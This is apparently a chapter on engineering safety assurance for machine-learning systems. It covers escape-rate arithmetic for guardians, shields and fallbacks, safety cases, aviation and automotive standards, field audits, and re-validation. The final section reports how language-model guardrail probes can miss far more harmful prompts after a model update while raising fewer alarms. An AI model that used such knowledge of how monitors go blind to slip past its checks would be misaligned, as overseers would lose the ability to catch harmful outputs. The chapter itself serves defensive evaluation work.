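To judge a whole system, a reviewer needs one number for how often an error gets past every safeguard and does harm.

### The escape rate

An error escapes when the primary model makes it and the guardian misses it, so

escape rate = primary model's error rate × guardian's miss rate on those errors.

The residual hazard is the primary model's error rate multiplied by the fraction of those errors that the guardian misses. Suppose the primary model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs and the guardian misses 10 percent of the errors in a benchmark, which gives an estimate of 0.1 percent. But the benchmark's errors came from other models or from deliberately damaged images. If the guardian misses 40 percent of the errors this primary model makes, the rate of undetected errors is 0.4 percent.

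The extra 0.3 percent is the covariance term in the formula from Ghanem, so shared difficulty accounts for three quarters of the escapes. The ratio of the two miss rates, 40/10 = 4, corresponds to the joint-failure ratio of two ensemble members. The comparison is fair only if the 10 percent is measured on errors introduced independently of the primary model, under the same operating conditions.

Engineers can measure the escape rate directly by running the guardian on the primary model's errors. If the primary model makes 100 errors on a probe set of 10,000 independent inputs and the guardian misses 40 of them, the escape rate is 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

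### The shield and the fallback

A verified shield can make some of the escaped errors harmless, but the fallback adds a risk of its own. The failure rate of the whole system is then

e × m × (1 − s) + r × f,

where

- e is the primary model's error rate
- m is the guardian's miss rate on those errors
- s is the share of escaped errors that the shield makes harmless
- r is the share of inputs the guardian rejects
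- f is the chance that the fallback does harm when it takes over.

Suppose the shield stops 70 percent of the errors that the guardian misses, the guardian rejects 5 percent of correct outputs, and the fallback fails once in 100 uses. In a million inputs, the primary model makes 10,000 errors. The guardian misses 4,000 of them, and the shield leaves 1,200 that do harm. The guardian rejects the other 6,000 errors and 49,500 correct outputs, so the system uses the fallback 55,500 times, and it fails 555 times. The total is 1,755 failures, or 0.18 percent of inputs. With the benchmark's miss rate of 10 percent, the total would have been 885.

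Estimating s takes as much care as estimating the miss rate. A shield that covers seven of the ten hazards in the hazard analysis may not stop 70 percent of escaped errors, because the other three may be the common ones. The shield's proof also depends on assumptions, such as how well the brakes work. If those assumptions fail in 5 percent of the cases the shield should cover, s falls from 70 to 66.5 percent and the harmful errors rise from 1,200 to 1,340. A shield that gets its distances from the same camera as the primary model could stop far fewer errors.

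The fallback's failure rate has to be estimated from the situations in which the guardian rejects outputs. A human pilot may land safely almost every time in clear weather, but a guardian that rejects foggy images will hand over to the pilot mostly in fog.

Counting final failures is safer than multiplying separate estimates. In the example, the probe set of 10,000 would produce 12 harmful escapes, or 0.12 percent, with an upper confidence limit of 0.21 percent. Multiplying the worst plausible values of e, m and 1 − s would give 0.28 percent.

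### The order of the layers

If every layer can only reject, their order doesn't affect which outputs get through, because an output has to pass them all. It does affect how much computation the system uses, so the checks that need the least computation should usually come first. The cascades for language models are different, because a later check can clear an earlier alarm.

For a vehicle, a sensible order is:

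1. Check the operating domain before the network runs, because the measured error rates apply only inside it.
2. Run the primary model or ensemble.
3. Check the output with the guardian before other software uses it.
4. Apply the shield to the final command, whether it comes from the primary model's controller or the fallback.

No learned component should be able to change the command after the shield, or the proof no longer covers what the vehicle does.

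Engineers should judge an added layer by the errors it catches that earlier layers missed. In Dario and colleagues' tests of runway guardians, box abstraction caught errors on 4.0 percent of images by itself, but on only another 2.8 percent when added to the rule check. The quantile limits caught 4.1 percent alone and 2.3 percent when added last.

The loss of availability also depends on how much the layers' false alarms overlap. If five layers each reject 2 percent of correct outputs, together they reject 9.6 percent when their false alarms are independent, but only 2 percent when the false alarms all occur on the same inputs.

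### Where to spend the effort

The table applies the formula to several changes in the example. All figures are per million inputs, and the last two columns show how much the result depends on the fallback.

| Change | Errors that do harm | Inputs sent to the fallback | Total failures, fallback fails 1 in 100 | Total failures, fallback fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 55,500 | 1,755 | 1,256 |
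| Primary model makes half as many errors of every kind | 600 | 52,750 | 1,128 | 653 |
| Primary model makes half as many errors, but only those the guardian already caught disappear | 1,200 | 50,750 | 1,708 | 1,251 |
| More different guardian misses 20% of errors, with the same false-alarm rate | 600 | 57,500 | 1,175 | 658 |
| Same guardian with a stricter threshold misses 20% of errors, but rejects 20% of correct outputs | 600 | 206,000 | 2,660 | 806 |
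| Narrower domain sends the hardest 10% of inputs, with half the errors, to the fallback | 600 | 147,750 | 2,078 | 748 |

Improving the primary model is worth much less if the gains are on easy inputs, and it can be expensive. The National Academies committee suggests plotting accuracy against the amount of training data to estimate how much more data a target accuracy would need, then weighing that cost against having other parts of the system handle the errors. If each doubling of the data removes a fifth of the errors, halving the error rate takes almost nine times as much data.

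A stricter threshold or a narrower domain makes the example system more dangerous if the fallback fails once in 100 uses, but safer with the better fallback. In general, the guardian should reject an output only if the output is more likely to cause harm than the fallback is. The shield leaves 30 percent of escaped errors harmful, so with the weaker fallback the guardian should reject only outputs that have more than a 3.3 percent chance of being wrong. A narrower domain is more attractive if the operator can avoid the excluded conditions, for example by not flying in fog, because the fallback then isn't needed for them.

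Narrowing the domain also requires a reliable way to detect departures from it. The committee recommends training the detector on examples from just outside the domain in every direction, then choosing a threshold that catches essentially all departures with an acceptable number of false alarms.

A different guardian helps in both columns, but it has to differ in more than its supplier. Ghanem lists six things that two models can share: training data, base model, training method and vendor, surrounding software, method of checking, and the standard they are checked against. Changing the vendor leaves much of the training data in common. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still build on the same base model. A conventional rule or a proof differs more fundamentally from a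 learned model, but only for the kinds of error it covers.

As with an ensemble's common failures, sorting the escaped errors by condition often shows which option is best.

None of the changes in the table would on its own meet a target of one failure in 10,000 (100 per million). The engineers would need to combine several changes or find a less demanding use for the system.

### The safety case

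A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its top claim might be that the aircraft's landing system fails at most once in a given number of landings. The argument divides that claim into smaller ones until each has supporting evidence, and lists its assumptions.

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: define the component's role and hazards, set its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model, and deploy it. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument.

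The verification template has separate branches for tests and proofs. A test result needs claims that the data represent the operating conditions, that the test computer represents the real one, and that verification was independent of development. A proof needs claims that the formal property captures the intended safety requirement and that the mathematical model represents the network and its environment. In an illustrative example, a stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a simulated fog level of 0.5. The case must then justify the claim that real fog will stay below that level, and a sceptical reviewer would also ask whether the simulated fog resembles real fog.

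Guardians belong mainly in the deployment stage, which requires monitoring during operation and a way to recover when the component no longer meets its requirements. The escape-rate calculation also belongs in this stage, with a claim and evidence for each of its five terms. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional networks such as image classifiers, so a safety case for a language model would need further work.

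UL 4600 is a safety-case standard for autonomous products, including self-driving trucks. According to the National Academies committee, it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, from design decisions to test procedures. A developer can use AMLAS for the learned component within a wider UL 4600 case.

Learned components may change more often than people can rewrite a safety case. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes software that rebuilds the case after each update and blocks deployment if a required claim fails. Such software could easily repeat a faulty rule in every case it rebuilds. For example, Zhao suggests 0.6 as a conservative combined score for an ensemble of two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If each score is the share of inputs a model gets right under attack, both models may be right on as few as 40 percent of inputs, so a system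 that needs them to agree could score only 0.4.

### What regulators and standards accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning guidance on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. On 10 November 2025 it opened a consultation on proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, and they do not bind applicants until the agency adopts them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reports that they cover assurance, human factors and ethics, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each field of aviation.

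SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee is drafting a standard for developing machine-learning systems, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until the final version is published, an applicant can use the draft as a guide but should agree with the regulator on what evidence to provide.

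For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 has been available since December 2024. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles and the properties that can support a convincing safety argument. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

For industry in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469 was published in January 2024. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a guide by a certification company, describes it as a foundation for the later ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, shows that part 1 of TS 22440 will contain requirements. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

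These documents affect the safeguards differently:

- **Guardians.** A guardian made of conventional software has the clearest route. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) treats non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment as a category of their own, so engineers can develop such a guardian under IEC 61508. A learned guardian is itself AI inside a safety function and needs much the same evidence as the primary model.
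- **Ensembles.** The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 included architectural measures for controlling failures, as ISO summarised it, and an ensemble is one such measure. The developer still has to show how often the members fail together.
- **Formal verification.** Aviation has accepted proofs as evidence for conventional software since the DO-333 supplement of 2011. For a neural network, the difficulty is showing that the proved property is the one that matters.

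The public summaries of these documents give no failure rate that developers may claim simply for having a vote, a guardian or a proof, so developers have to justify any rate they claim.

### Estimate misses during operation

The estimate made before deployment is only a starting point. The system should log each guardian score and decision, the fallback's action, the operating conditions, and the versions of the model, guardian and threshold.

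A change in the rejection rate is the easiest warning to monitor. If the example guardian checks 20,000 independent inputs a day, it should reject about 1,110 of them, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 1,210 rejections. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a camera system needs a wider limit or should count rejections by flight. A higher rejection rate can mean more errors or more false alarms, and engineers can distinguish the two by checking a sample of the rejected outputs.

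Missed errors don't trigger an alarm, so people also have to check a sample of accepted outputs. To find more errors, they can check a larger share of the outputs that the guardian almost rejected, as long as they weight the results correctly. In the example, the guardian accepts 944,500 outputs in a million. The table shows a possible audit of 1,000 outputs from each group.

| Group | Outputs | Wrong in the sample of 1,000 | Estimated errors |
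|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, score near the threshold | 94,500 | 33 | 3,119 |
| Accepted, score far from the threshold | 850,000 | 1 | 850 |
| Rejected | 55,500 | 108 | 5,994 |

The guardian has therefore missed an estimated 3,969 of 9,963 errors, or 40 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the large middle group, where one error in the sample could mean anywhere from about 20 to 4,700 errors in total, so the next audit should take more samples from that group. Auditors should also judge each output before they see the guardian's verdict because, as Ghanem points out, a person who reads the verdict first is no longer independent of it.

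By the 3/n rule, audits, like tests, become impractical for very rare errors. They still matter because some of the guardian's assumptions can't be tested before deployment. For example, a test of a novelty detector assumes that the unfamiliar objects in the test resemble those the detector will encounter in use. The National Academies committee adds that networks learn only the features they needed in training, so an object that is new in some other respect may look familiar. The committee recommends that engineers continually identify new kinds of object, collect data on them, retrain the network and adapt the controller.

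Operating a system can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly classified tissue as cancerous but marked too little of it on the map. The discovery led the team to revise its hazard analysis.

### Re-validate after every update

An update can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest intact:

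| What changed | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model | Error rate, guardian's miss and false-alarm rates, proofs about the network | Proof of a shield that works with any network |
| Guardian or threshold | Miss rate, false-alarm rate, load on the fallback | Primary model's error rate and proofs |
| Chip or software library | Tests on the new platform, proofs that depend on rounding | Hazard analysis |
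| Operating conditions | Hazard analysis, all measured rates, the shield's physical assumptions | Proofs for input sets that are still relevant |

The first row is easy to overlook because the guardian itself has not changed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (November 2026) measured what happens to a guardian probe when the language model it reads is updated. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to reject 1 percent of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version and kept the same probe and threshold. They studied 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for 18 tests in total.

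In the first phase, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. That test is the most worrying for safety, because the share of harmful prompts the probe missed rose from 26.2 to 63.5 percent. If harmful requests were equally common before and after, this would multiply the escape rate by 2.4, and the only outward sign would be fewer alarms.

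AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these tests, so a check based on it flagged none of the 18 probes. AUROC can miss such problems because it depends only on how prompts rank against each other. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations. The ranking stays the same, but the share of harmless prompts above the old threshold rises from 1 to 15 percent.

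The second phase is closer to ordinary practice. Six of the seven updates in the first phase turned a basic text-prediction model into one that follows instructions, and few operators would make that change while a guardian was in use. Most updates in the second phase were between models that already followed instructions, and the last four training steps it covered changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter. The phases also differed in data and input format, so the results don't show which kinds of update are safe. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

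Shire and Kim recommend running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and counting the alarms, which requires no new labels. Across 156 combinations of model and layer, this check identified 94 percent of the probes whose false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89 percent of the others. The stored set should include difficult prompts, such as harmless ones that sound dangerous, because after one update the false-alarm rate more than doubled on those but rose by only 17 percent on ordinary harmless prompts.

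If the false-alarm rate has moved, engineers can choose a new threshold from the same prompts. In the first phase, this brought the rate back to within about 2 percent of its target in all nine tests, but it did not always restore detection. In the test where the false-alarm rate had risen most, the probe caught 39.6 percent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 percent with the new threshold. Engineers therefore also need labelled harmful prompts and the updated model's own errors to calculate the new escape rate.
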